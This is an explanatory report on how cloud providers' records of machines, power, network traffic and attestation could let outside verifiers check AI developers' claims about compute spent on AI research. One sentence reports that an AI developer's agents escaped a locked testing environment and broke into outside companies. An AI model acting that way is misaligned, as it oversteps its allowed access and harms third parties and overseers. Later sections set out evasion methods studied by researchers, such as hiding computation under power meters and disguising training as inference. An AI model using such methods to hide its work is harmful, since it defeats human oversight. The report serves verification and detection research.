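# Cloud providers and AI developers as separate record keepers for verifying AI research

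## Why a verifier might want records from the cloud provider

Companies that build the most advanced AI models need tens of thousands of specialised chips at a time, and many of these companies rent the chips instead of buying them. The *compute provider*, such as Amazon or Microsoft, owns, houses and maintains the hardware. The *developer*, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, decides what the hardware calculates. Each firm keeps records of its own part, the provider to bill its customer and the developer to manage its projects. A third party who wants to know what a developer has been doing might therefore compare the two firms' records. This is now relevant to AI research that AI systems themselves carry out, because since the middle of 2026 many people in the industry have wanted a way to limit such research and check that everyone keeps to the limit.

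Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours over a thirty-day month. Under an agreement, its AI systems may spend at most 15 per cent of those hours, or 10.8 million, on AI research. At the end of the month the developer declares that they spent 10 million. A *verifier*, which may be a regulator, an appointed auditor, a treaty body or the inspectorate of a rival state, must then decide whether to believe the figure. The verifier did not watch the work happen, and the declaration comes from the party with the most reason to understate it.

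*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a developer might work out what share of its computing goes to capabilities research. The developer's engineers would record every job in a database, with the chip-hours, the user and the time window. Entries for research jobs would also include the code, the datasets and a pointer to any AI system that started the job. The developer would then sort the jobs, partly by hand and partly with AI, into those that improve its models' capabilities and those that do not. It would also estimate how many chips stood idle and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the result. In the paper's example, capabilities research uses 66 per cent of the computing without a limit and 20 per cent with one.

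But every entry in that database comes from the developer. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method would not withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create, and they propose extra auditing to strengthen it. They list deception by executives, and conspiracies inside the company that its leaders don't know about, among the dangers that remain after publication. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says an auditor must confirm that the compute it can see follows the declared split and that there is no compute it can't see. Outsiders can do little of either at present. Anthropic told investors in its 2026 share filing that it runs its compute as one pool for all its work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* put training, research and internal use at 66 per cent or more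 of spending in the first half of the year, but Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split.

When an AI developer rents a cluster, the cloud provider knows how many machines it supplied. The provider's records are separate from the developer's database, so a verifier could use them to check what the developer reports.

### Renting a cluster

These chips are *accelerators*, which perform huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. The common kinds are graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A *node* is one computer containing several accelerators, and a *cluster* is a group of nodes on a shared network that can work on one task together. An *accelerator-hour* is one accelerator in use for one hour, and it is the unit the developer in the example used in its declaration. Building such clusters has a high upfront cost, and large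 operators do it more cheaply than small ones, so developers often rent. Anthropic, for instance, has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft over periods of up to ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

A rented cluster runs software from both the cloud provider and the AI developer. The provider commonly runs a *hypervisor*, a program that divides a physical machine into several virtual ones, each of which behaves like a separate computer to the customer. The provider uses the hypervisor to keep customers apart and to assign and reclaim machines, and customers' programs ordinarily cannot reach it. Some large customers instead rent *bare metal*, physical machines with no provider hypervisor. In both cases, the developer runs its own *orchestration* software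 on top, which queues jobs, assigns machines to them, restarts failed jobs and launches AI agents.

An *AI agent* is an AI model inside a program that lets it act. The program carries out each command the model issues and returns the result, until the task ends. In AI research, the task might be to make training the next model cheaper. The agent writes code for an experiment, submits it to the cluster, reads the result and tries a variant. It may also start other agents to try more variants in parallel. Running the agent's model (called *inference*) and running its experiments both use accelerator-hours, so a limit on agents' research has to count both. That is why Dean and Larsen want the log to link each agent with the jobs it started.

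Outsiders cannot easily establish how much research AI agents already do. METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risk, spent eleven weeks in 2026 with Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from the company's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic blacked out most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Part of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that from public models alone one could still argue that there was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Anthropic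 holds the data that contradict this reading.

### The call for limits that others can check

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" was launched on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatories, all employees of companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems (text reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi). They added that society might need to buy time, but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international cooperation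 on technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, but did not ask for a slowdown now. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it.

OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The prisoner's dilemma in that headline is why limits need checking. A company that holds back alone loses ground and gains little safety, so each will hold back only if it can see that the others are too. Fortune (2026) noted that some experts look to nuclear arms control as a model, in which both sides accept constraints and can inspect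 each other.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes pacing to mean moderating when developers reach a given level of AI capability. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, finds the word vague. Its August 2026 report proposes naming the research activities that carry severe risks, setting thresholds for them, and encouraging companies that cross a threshold to move chips and staff towards safety work or wider use of existing models. It also warns against slowing AI lightly, since more capable systems could bring new medicines and faster growth. Limits can take many forms, but Lifland argues, with medium confidence, that nearly all of them require an account of the chips, because the obvious way to evade almost any rule is to break it on machines that nobody is monitoring. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities research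 from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. That cap is stricter than the ceiling in the example because it covers people's research as well as agents'.

One attraction of cloud provider records is that they already exist, while engineers are still building new instruments to check developers' claims. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of claims that a developer might one day prove, such as that a group of chips is only serving a finished model and not training anything, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo, a hardware firm, is assembling a pilot that taps the network of a rack of chips and recomputes samples of the work.

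### The provider as an intermediary

Computing is easier to check than most of what goes into an AI model. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the United Nations' scientific advisers, notes that inspectors can measure it, for example in operations per second or the number of connected devices, and that only a few companies have enough of it. Andreas Haeberlen set out the idea that a cloud provider and its customer could hold each other to account in a 2009 paper on the "accountable cloud". *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the provider's position to regulate AI. It argues that governments depend heavily on what AI companies report about themselves, that the companies have growing incentives to obscure this information, and that a provider, as an intermediary, could serve the regulator in four roles.

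As a *securer*, the provider protects the developer's models and data from theft and sabotage. Providers already do much of this for commercial reasons by guarding and locking their buildings, keeping firmware up to date and running firewalls. The developer remains responsible for the layers it controls. Heim and colleagues judge that the usual protection is enough against opportunists if the developer does its share, but not against expert attackers with money and patience.

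As a *record keeper*, the provider collects and retains information about who its customers are and how much computing they use. It already does this to bill them, plan capacity and show that it has delivered the promised service. Governments could use this information to follow how demand for computing is developing and to connect an account to a real legal entity, and it could help investigators trace the source of an accident. Heim and colleagues propose that in many cases the provider would keep the records and release them only when a regulator had legal grounds to ask.

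Heim and colleagues use *verifier* to mean the provider, whereas in the case of the 10 million accelerator-hours the verifier is an outside party. As verifier, the provider would confirm the customer's identity, estimate what kind of work is running and how much computing it uses, and compare the answers with what the customer has reported. Heim and colleagues imagine a rule under which developers must notify the government before any training run above a certain size. A developer tells its provider that it is training several small models, which the rule does not cover. The provider checks whether the pattern of use fits that account and flags the case if it does not. Spot checks might be enough for less risky work, with continuous monitoring for the riskiest. Providers would also need common standards, since a developer could otherwise stay below a threshold by dividing its work among several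 of them.

Finally, as an *enforcer*, the provider can refuse to supply a customer that breaks the rules. It can also take milder steps, such as withholding machines until the developer proves it has notified the government, slowing or stopping a single job, or imposing a fine. Heim and colleagues separate this role from verification because a regulator may act on intelligence that didn't come through the provider, and may respond to a violation the provider found with some other penalty.

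Heim and colleagues model their scheme on banking. A state cannot watch everyone who might launder money, so it requires banks to identify their customers (under "know your customer" rules), keep records of transactions, ask about suspicious ones, report them and sometimes block them. They see regulating AI through cloud providers as similarly efficient, because each provider serves many AI companies, the scale of a customer's use shows whether it deserves attention, and far fewer firms can host frontier AI than can hold deposits. The US government had already begun to borrow from banking in Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which called for providers to identify their foreign customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Heim and colleagues' proposal also covers companies that supply their own computing, so that none can avoid the duties by calling its use internal.

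### The argument in six premises

Heim and colleagues mainly considered what a provider could do for a regulator. A further claim is that a verifier who has both the provider's and the developer's records can test a declaration about AI research in a way that the developer's records alone do not allow. The argument for this claim depends on six premises.

1. On a rented cluster, the provider and the developer each run layers of the system that the other cannot freely change.
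2. The records that the provider creates in running its layers bear on what the verifier needs to know, which here is how much AI research took place.
3. Those records are independent of the developer's, in the sense that a false entry in the developer's records does not make a matching false entry in the provider's much more likely.
4. Comparing the two sets for the same period, and requiring an explanation for every difference, exposes false declarations.
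5. The verifier can obtain the provider's records.
6. Enough frontier computing runs on rented clusters for the method to matter.

Suppose that, in the example, the developer's agents actually used 20 million accelerator-hours for research, while customers used 45 million and 7 million stood idle. To hide the excess, the developer moves 10 million hours from research to customer service in its own log. The total is still 72 million, so a bill for 100,000 machines matches the log, and the provider's records help only if they also contain some trace of the kind of work the machines did. If the developer had instead left 20,000 of its rented machines out of the log, a list of the machines on the bill would be enough to prompt questions. Neither record is useful if the contract between the two firms keeps it from the verifier, or if someone at the provider has agreed to alter it. Premises 1 to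 5 must therefore all hold for any one cluster. Premise 6 determines how many developers' declarations the method could check, since a developer that owns its machines has no cloud provider to ask for records.

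## Who controls each layer of a rented cluster, and who keeps its records

Under premise 1, the provider and the developer each run layers of a rented cluster that the other cannot freely change. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), a paper on catching customers who disguise AI training as other work, describes a simple version of this *split control*, in which a cloud customer controls the programs it starts but not the host machine's operating system, hypervisor or hardware. That description fits some rented clusters, but on others the developer also controls the operating system, there is no provider hypervisor, and the provider may have no practical way to look inside the machines.

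### From the building to the agents

The lowest layer is the building, with its power supply and cooling. The provider runs the building or leases it from a landlord, and meters the electricity without needing any customer's cooperation. Heim and colleagues note that the EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity to report their energy use, incoming and outgoing data traffic, and the total data they store and process.

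The next layer includes the machines' *firmware*, the built-in software that starts a computer before its operating system loads, and the *baseboard management controller*, a small second computer on a server's motherboard. The controller has its own memory and network connection, and technicians use it to manage the server remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper from the chip designer NVIDIA, explain that a technician who logs in to it gets full access to the server, including a virtual screen and keyboard, control of the power, and an inventory of the accelerators. The controller can also read the accelerators' *performance counters*, circuits that count events inside the chip. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the counters on NVIDIA's H100 accelerator already track calculations,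 memory accesses and traffic between chips, but engineers built them for debugging and not to resist tampering. A provider that keeps the controller's login can therefore access each machine without going through the customer's operating system.

The provider also controls the network, even when it rents out whole physical machines. Its switches count the traffic through each port, so it can tell how much data a machine exchanged and when. Either the hypervisor or an *offload card* keeps customers apart. An offload card is a network card with its own processor, which handles networking and security in place of the server's main processor. NVIDIA's BlueField cards can isolate customers' networks from each other in this way, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*. The provider's management software assigns machines to customers and records who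 had which machine, and for how long, for billing.

A developer that rents storage keeps its datasets and saved models on the provider's equipment. The provider measures how much data is stored and how often machines read it. Whether the provider can also read the contents depends on who holds the encryption keys.

The developer usually controls the operating system and the layers above it. The operating system logs who signed in and which programs ran. The job scheduler, which is part of the developer's orchestration software, records the user, machines and times of each job. The agent software records the commands that each agent issued and any other agents it started. These logs would supply the data for the database that Dean and Larsen want developers to keep.

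The table covers the common case of a developer that rents whole virtual machines and runs its own software inside them. The last column assumes that whoever administers the system holding a record can alter or delete it.

| Layer | Who operates it | Record it produces as a matter of course | Who stores the record | Who could alter or delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Provider or its landlord | Electricity readings, temperatures, entry logs | Provider or landlord; the power company has its own total for the site | Provider or landlord, but not the power company's copy |
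| Firmware and management controller | Provider | Inventory, firmware versions, machine health | Provider | Provider |
| Network | Provider | Traffic volume and timing, faults | Provider | Provider |
| Hypervisor or offload card | Provider | Which customer had which machine, and when | Provider | Provider |
| Storage | Provider, if the developer rents it as a service | Volume of data, reads and writes | Provider | Provider; the developer can delete its data but not the meter reading |
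| Operating system | Developer | Sign-ins, programs started, errors | Developer | Developer |
| Job scheduler | Developer | User, machines, start and end of each job | Developer | Developer |
| Agent software | Developer | Commands, results, other agents started | Developer | Developer, and possibly an agent with write access to the log |

A developer cannot edit the provider's readings, but it can change what the instruments measure. Heim and colleagues judge that a customer would find it very difficult or impossible to falsify how many machines it rents or for how long. Power draw and network traffic are easier to distort because the customer can change how its programs run, though this makes them substantially less efficient.

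The table broadly follows the division of responsibilities that cloud companies publish for their customers. Heim and colleagues took theirs from Google Cloud, Amazon and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI. The provider must guard its buildings, update firmware, run firewalls, dispose of old machines securely and isolate customers from one another. The customer's responsibilities include its data, its staff's security training and access permissions. Providers also offer tools for managing users, encrypting stored data and filtering traffic, so some provider software runs in the customer's layers under settings the customer controls. These documents assign responsibility for preventing security failures, but they do not oblige either firm to keep a log that would satisfy a verifier.

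### What the provider already collects

Heim and colleagues also studied what providers know about their customers. They interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and read the privacy policies of Amazon, CoreWeave, FluidStack, Google Cloud, Lambda and Microsoft. Every provider needs customer information such as names, billing addresses, payment details and the IP addresses people sign in from, although customers can falsify much of this. Providers also collect billing data, which covers the hardware each customer requested and how many hours they had it. To keep the service running properly, they record power consumption and the traffic between nodes.

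Providers collect data less uniformly inside the node. The relevant readings there are how busy an accelerator's cores are and how fast data moves in and out of its memory. Some providers take these readings, partly to optimise their services, and Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research based on such data. But Heim and colleagues describe the readings as difficult to collect on bare metal, where the provider has no software on the machine. Providers do not ordinarily collect the customer's code, training data or training settings, because their systems are designed to prevent them from inspecting or retaining these.

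How long a provider keeps these records depends on the law and its business needs. No one designed them for checking declarations about AI research, so a reading from several months ago may no longer exist.

The newer evidence supports the 2024 picture more firmly for billing and power than for readings from inside the node. Ansari rates providers' billing records and technical metadata as usable for governance now, including accelerator-hours, chip types, network layout, power draw and bandwidth. That rating relies largely on Heim and colleagues' own work, so it adds little independent evidence of what providers do today. CoreWeave, one of the companies in the 2024 sample, announced a new security framework in October 2026 whose stated aim is that customers should not have to trust CoreWeave. Customers can hold the keys to their stored data in their own systems. CoreWeave's staff may enter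 a customer's node only when the customer authorises it for a specific purpose, and their access ends with the task. None of the framework's six parts concerns billing or power, so CoreWeave can still count its nodes and meter them. Whether it can also take readings inside a node will depend more on what the customer permits.

### Where the line falls in four arrangements

*MaLV-OS* (2025), a paper on operating systems for machine learning in the cloud, describes two main ways a provider can give rented virtual machines access to accelerators. In full virtualisation, the customer uses a virtual accelerator, and software outside the customer's control runs between it and the physical chip. In *passthrough*, the customer's virtual machine uses the physical accelerator directly. Earlier studies found that passthrough causes almost no loss of speed, but *MaLV-OS* measured an average loss of 13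 per cent.

Passthrough leaves the hypervisor with little to record. When the virtual machine starts, the hypervisor assigns it one or more whole accelerators and sets which parts of the server's memory those accelerators may reach. The customer's operating system then loads the *driver*, the program through which other software uses the accelerator. The driver sends its commands straight to the chip, and the chip fetches its data from the virtual machine's memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that only the driver inside the customer's virtual machine accesses the accelerator. The hypervisor does not relay the commands, so it has no log of them. If a job launches a million small calculations in an hour, the hypervisor records only that one virtual machine had eight accelerators for that hour, just as it would if the accelerators had stood idle.

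A provider that wants more detail can poll the accelerators' counters through the driver, but then it depends on software the customer controls. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* assumes in its results that an evader can neither switch off the polling nor feed the monitor false readings. The paper acknowledges that software alone cannot guarantee either condition and that the chips themselves would have to enforce them.

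With passthrough, the developer controls the virtual machine and its accelerators, and the provider controls the hypervisor. The provider can still do more than its routine records show. Without special protection, a hypervisor can read the memory of the virtual machines it hosts, so an administrator could copy the developer's code or model. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* gives this as a reason model owners cannot simply trust the company running the machines. Customers that need only a fraction of an accelerator share the chip with others. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that this sharing hides low-level measurements and makes it hard to tell who used the computing. This matters less for frontier developers, who rent whole machines.

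On bare metal the developer installs the operating system and is responsible for all the software on the server's main processor. This is available at the scale on which frontier developers work. Google's A5X service, according to IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026), offers bare-metal machines in clusters of up to 80,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin accelerators on one site and up to 960,000 across several. The provider still knows which machines it handed over, runs the network and supplies the power, and it may also keep control of the management controller and the offload card.

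The offload card could become a more important source of records. According to IT-Online's *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (2026), NVIDIA's OpenShell Reference Architecture is a design for running AI agents inside set boundaries. It uses BlueField offload cards to monitor agents' behaviour from outside the main processor and to stop any agent that tries to leave its boundary. If the provider administered the card, it could hold a record of what agents did, which it otherwise lacks on bare metal. The log would be another developer record if the developer administered the card. NVIDIA presents the design as a way for businesses to control their own agents, and the design does not require the provider to administer the card.

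Some providers also run the scheduler. On Google's managed training clusters, for example, the developer submits a job, and Google's software queues it and finds the machines. The provider's control then extends up through the scheduler, and it has a list of jobs with their sizes and durations. But the list is only as detailed as the jobs. A developer could submit a single job that holds 10,000 accelerators for a month and run its own scheduler inside it, and the provider's list would contain one entry for 7.2 million accelerator-hours. The developer would also write any description attached to the job. Heim and colleagues count managed services like these as compute provision when customers can run what they like on them, but not services that only give access to a finished model.

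Finally, a provider may build a campus mainly or entirely for one developer. *Neoclouds*, companies that specialise in renting out accelerators, often serve a small number of large customers. According to NDTV Profit's *What Are AI Neoclouds*, the Australian neocloud Sharon AI has a five-year contract worth $1.32 billion with one undisclosed AI lab, and expects to deploy more than 62,000 accelerators in New Zealand by the middle of 2027. On a campus with a single customer, the provider has no other customers to isolate it from, and may charge a fixed fee for the capacity instead of counting hours, in which case the bill shows only that the developer had the whole campus. The electricity reading becomes more useful, because all the power beyond cooling and other overheads goes to one developer's machines.

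The contract determines which layers the provider controls on such a campus. The provider may maintain the machines and the network, as it would for any bare-metal customer, or it may run only the building and leave the developer to administer everything in it. In the second case, the provider has only electricity readings and entry logs, and the cluster is close to one that the developer owns.

### How confidential computing moves the line

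Companies have long encrypted data in storage and in transit across networks. But a processor had to decrypt the data to work on it, and whoever controlled the host machine could read it at that point. *Confidential computing* protects data during this step with hardware that encrypts and isolates a customer's work while it runs. The hardware can also produce proof of its identity and configuration for the customer, a process called *attestation*.

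Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the sequence for a virtual machine. The host's operator switches the accelerators into confidential mode and restarts them, and each one runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA. The hypervisor then creates a confidential virtual machine, and the main processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor cannot reach. Inside the virtual machine, the customer's driver agrees on a shared secret key with the accelerator's firmware. The driver encrypts data for the accelerator and puts it in ordinary memory that the host can read, and the accelerator fetches the data before decrypting it. Newer processors and accelerators can encrypt the link between them directly and skip this step. When the virtual machine shuts down, the hardware destroys the keys.

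Attestation happens before the accelerator starts the customer's work. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the factory fuses a private key into each accelerator chip, and no software can read it. The accelerator uses this key to sign a report on its hardware and firmware, and the main processor adds its own measurements of the protected environment. An NVIDIA service compares the reports with reference values for approved versions. Once they match, the customer can safely release the key that decrypts its model.

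Once a developer turns on confidential computing, the provider can no longer read the developer's code, data or model from the memory of the virtual machine or the accelerator. NVIDIA's accelerators also block every path from the management controller to the customer's data, so the controller gets only anonymous readings of each card's health. In full confidential mode, the accelerators switch off their performance counters, which removes the readings that Heim and colleagues found some providers collecting inside the node.

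The provider still knows which machines the customer has and since when. Traffic between machines still crosses its switches, so it can measure the volume and timing of that traffic even when it is encrypted. The accelerators still draw power, which can be measured without access to the machine's software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current flowing to a GPU with a Rogowski coil, a sensor that loops around a cable. The provider can also still cut off the power or the network, a kind of attack that Nertney and Mandakolathur say the technology does not protect against.

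Attestation adds a record that the chip signs and that neither the provider nor the developer writes. A provider that swapped in different hardware or altered the firmware would have to defeat the chip's protections to hide the change. Those protections are not absolute, and NVIDIA does not claim that they withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A larger limitation for a verifier is that attestation is typically a one-time event at startup, according to NVIDIA. It can establish that a particular accelerator with approved firmware was running in a protected environment at that time, but it does not log the experiments that agents ran there afterward. The attestation report also normally goes to the customer, who uses it to decide whether to trust the provider's machines.

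NVIDIA now offers AI labs a bare-metal version of confidential computing, which gives the developer still more control. The lab operates and verifies the environment itself and, as NVIDIA puts it, keeps the infrastructure provider "outside the trusted boundary". According to NVIDIA's documentation, the customer's host software and administrators remain trusted. In a confidential virtual machine, the hardware shields the work from whoever runs the host, but here the developer runs the host. The technology therefore protects the developer from the provider but doesn't restrain the developer's own administrators, whom a verifier would most want to check.

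### How far protection reaches in 2026

A frontier training run uses many accelerators, so the number that one protected environment can hold matters. On Hopper, the NVIDIA generation that includes the H100, a confidential virtual machine could use one accelerator with full protection. NVIDIA later added a mode for eight accelerators and the four switches that connect them, with attestation of both. But data passing among the eight accelerators was unencrypted, according to NVIDIA's release notes.

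Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has circuits that encrypt this traffic at close to full speed, but software support came later. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a customer reported that the link between accelerators was missing from an eight-accelerator confidential machine. Someone replied that a coming release would add support, and the thread ends with confirmation that eight-accelerator systems worked with a newer driver. NVIDIA now lists encrypted operation across up to eight accelerators for two Blackwell systems, the B200 and the B300.

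The protection appears to slow inference only modestly. NVIDIA ran a large open model on a B300 system with the protection on and off, and throughput was between 1 and 7.5 per cent lower with it on, depending on the length of the text and the number of simultaneous requests. These are the company's own measurements, and they do not cover training, which depends more heavily on fast communication between accelerators.

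NVIDIA's newest generation, Rubin, extends a single protected environment to a rack of 72 accelerators, 36 main processors and the links among them. This is nine times the size of the Blackwell version, but a cluster of 80,000 accelerators would still need more than 1,100 such racks, and traffic between racks leaves the protected environment. In its design for confidential containers (isolated packages of software that run on shared machines), NVIDIA warns that the protection does not extend to network and storage security outside it. A developer would have to encrypt traffic between racks separately to hide its contents from the provider. CoreWeave encrypts data moving across its own backbone, but as the provider, it operates that encryption itself.

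Customers already use confidential computing on other companies' clouds. According to NVIDIA, Apple is expanding its Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple devices, onto Google Cloud machines that use NVIDIA's confidential computing. This is inference for the public, which is easier to divide into separate requests than a training run is. GamesBeat lists CoreWeave, Lambda and Microsoft Azure among the providers adopting NVIDIA's system, and in April 2026 Google was offering a preview of confidential virtual machines with one type of Blackwell accelerator. In October 2026 CoreWeave still described protection across processors, accelerators and the links between them as a planned offering. It plans to start with selected bare-metal machines, where a provider already has the least access to what happens inside.

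## What the provider's records can show about AI research

Under premise 2, the provider's records of machines, hours, power and traffic give some evidence of how much AI research took place. A verifier can use them to work out how much computation a developer could have done, and sometimes roughly how much it did. It is much harder to tell whether that computation was research, and when AI agents do the research, the provider's records may contain no sign of it.

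### Counting the calculations

Heim and colleagues use the term *compute accounting* for estimating how much calculation a customer did, or could have done, on a cluster. The theoretical form multiplies the number of accelerators rented, the peak speed of each, the length of the rental, and the *utilisation*, which is the average share of peak speed that the chips reach. Their example uses the threshold in Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations (usually single multiplications or additions). They estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100 accelerators for 90 days, at 34 per cent utilisation, to reach that threshold.

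The example leaves out the peak speed. An H100 can do close to 10¹⁵ operations a second with the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the calculation is:

60,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 × 0.34 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about 60 per cent over the threshold, and the customer would have crossed it after roughly 57 days. The result depends on the assumed peak, since a peak of about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would bring the total to only 10²⁶. A chip has several peaks because it calculates faster with shorter numbers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that the A100, an older NVIDIA accelerator, reaches 19.5 trillion operations a second with 32-bit numbers on its general-purpose cores, and 312 trillion with 16-bit numbers or 624 trillion with 8-bit integers on its specialised cores. A total in operations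 is therefore hard to interpret unless the number format is also given.

The provider's billing records give the number of accelerators and how long the customer had them, and the chip's manufacturer publishes the peak speeds. Utilisation is a guess unless someone measures it. At 100 per cent utilisation, the example gives 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations, the most the customer could have done on those machines with 16-bit numbers. This limit is the most dependable figure a verifier can get from a bill, but it doesn't show how the computing was split between kinds of work.

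Heim and colleagues note that providers charge for on-demand machines by the second or the hour, but for reserved machines by periods of days to months. A developer with a long reservation pays for its machines even when they are idle, so the bill doesn't show how much the developer used them.

They recommend that providers estimate how fast a customer is calculating as well as the total amount of calculation. Even if a developer divided a training run among several providers, each could then see that the developer was calculating at the speed of a reportable run. Records of data entering and leaving the cluster could also indicate whether machines elsewhere had taken part.

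The empirical form of compute accounting replaces the assumed utilisation with measurements. Where bare metal or confidential computing prevents the provider from taking readings inside the node, it has to rely on power and network traffic. Heim and colleagues caution that power does not rise in proportion to the work done.

### How much work a power reading can hide

Kimpson, Baker and Graham quantify this problem. They assume that the developer declares some work, that the verifier has confirmed this work ran, and that a meter the developer cannot tamper with records the machine's total energy use. The developer then tries to run extra calculations without pushing the total above what the declared work could plausibly have used.

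Operations differ in how much energy they need, which lets a developer hide work. On an A100, the operation that used the most energy in the experiments, at 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), was on 32-bit numbers chosen to make the circuits switch as much as possible. The one that used the least, at 0.79 picojoules, was an 8-bit operation on zeros. If the verifier allows for a high-energy way of running the declared work, the developer can run it in a low-energy way and use the difference for hidden work.

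Let *h* be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up, with the verifier able to confirm that this work used 16-bit numbers. The measurements then limit the hidden work, as a fraction of the machine's 16-bit capacity, to the smaller of two amounts:

- (1.09*h* + 0.13) / 0.51, which is the limit set by energy
- 2 × (1 − *h*), which is the limit set by time

In the energy limit, 1.09 picojoules is the difference between the 16-bit operations that use the most and least energy. The 0.13 reflects uncertainty about the machine's idle power, spread over every operation it could have done. A hidden operation uses at least 0.51 picojoules after subtracting idle power. The time limit reflects the need to fit hidden work into the hours that the declared work leaves free, and it includes a factor of 2 because the A100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

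More declared work lets the developer hide more energy use but leaves less time for hidden work. The two limits meet when declared work fills about 42 per cent of the machine. At that point, the meter could miss up to 1.16 times the calculation the machine could do in the whole period with 16-bit numbers. A real schedule might not reach this worst case, since the declared work, idle power and hidden work would all have to use as little energy as possible. But Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that matched the expected energy and hid at least 0.41 times the machine's 16-bit capacity.

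The bound falls to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions considered, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work under observed conditions. Power records alone are thus weak evidence of total computation, but they are much stronger when paired with a detailed declaration that the verifier can test. The numbers come from one A100 and its built-in energy counter, so a study with an external meter and many machines could find a different range.

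### Recognising a training run

*Workload classification* means inferring the kind of work from measurements, without reading the customer's code or data. The size of the rental is one clue, since a customer with tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network probably intends to train a large model. Heim and colleagues also expected large training runs to keep the accelerators steadily busy, exchange data between them in recognisable patterns, and send little traffic to the internet.

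A 2022 classifier, built on data from inside the machines, reportedly distinguished AI jobs of ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. This accuracy seems unlikely to carry over to commercial clusters, because researchers mostly generated such data by running the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even if it did, an error rate of 5 per cent could be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

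*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested classifiers against an operator who hides its work. It used 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, with nine of each chip's built-in measurements, such as power, temperature and memory use, recorded once a second. Its classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. The researchers then alternated between inventing disguises and retraining the classifier on them. In the last round the evader could study the classifier's internals. One trick was to run a copy of the classifier alongside the work and train only while the copy rated training as unlikely. Such tricks got past the existing classifier up to 94 per cent of the time. After retraining on other tricks from that round, the classifier caught 43 to 87 per cent of cases of a trick it had not seen. Training spread over several GPUs was easier to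 catch, at 99.6 per cent or more, because the evader must also disguise the communication between chips.

Unlike these readings, a probe on the power cable does not depend on software that the customer may control. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a Rogowski coil to the power cable of one H200 accelerator and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training was recognisable mainly by a brief dip in the accelerator's current during the *optimiser update*, the step that changes the model's parameters. The dip probably occurs because memory speed limits this step.

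Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. They broke the update into pieces, slowed the work down, mixed training with decoy inference, or mixed inference with LoRA, a method that updates only a small part of a model. They trained a classifier on three of the disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training in every case except LoRA mixed with inference, where it caught 48 to 88 per cent. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so an operator using them would need many more accelerator-hours for the same result, which might show up in compute accounting.

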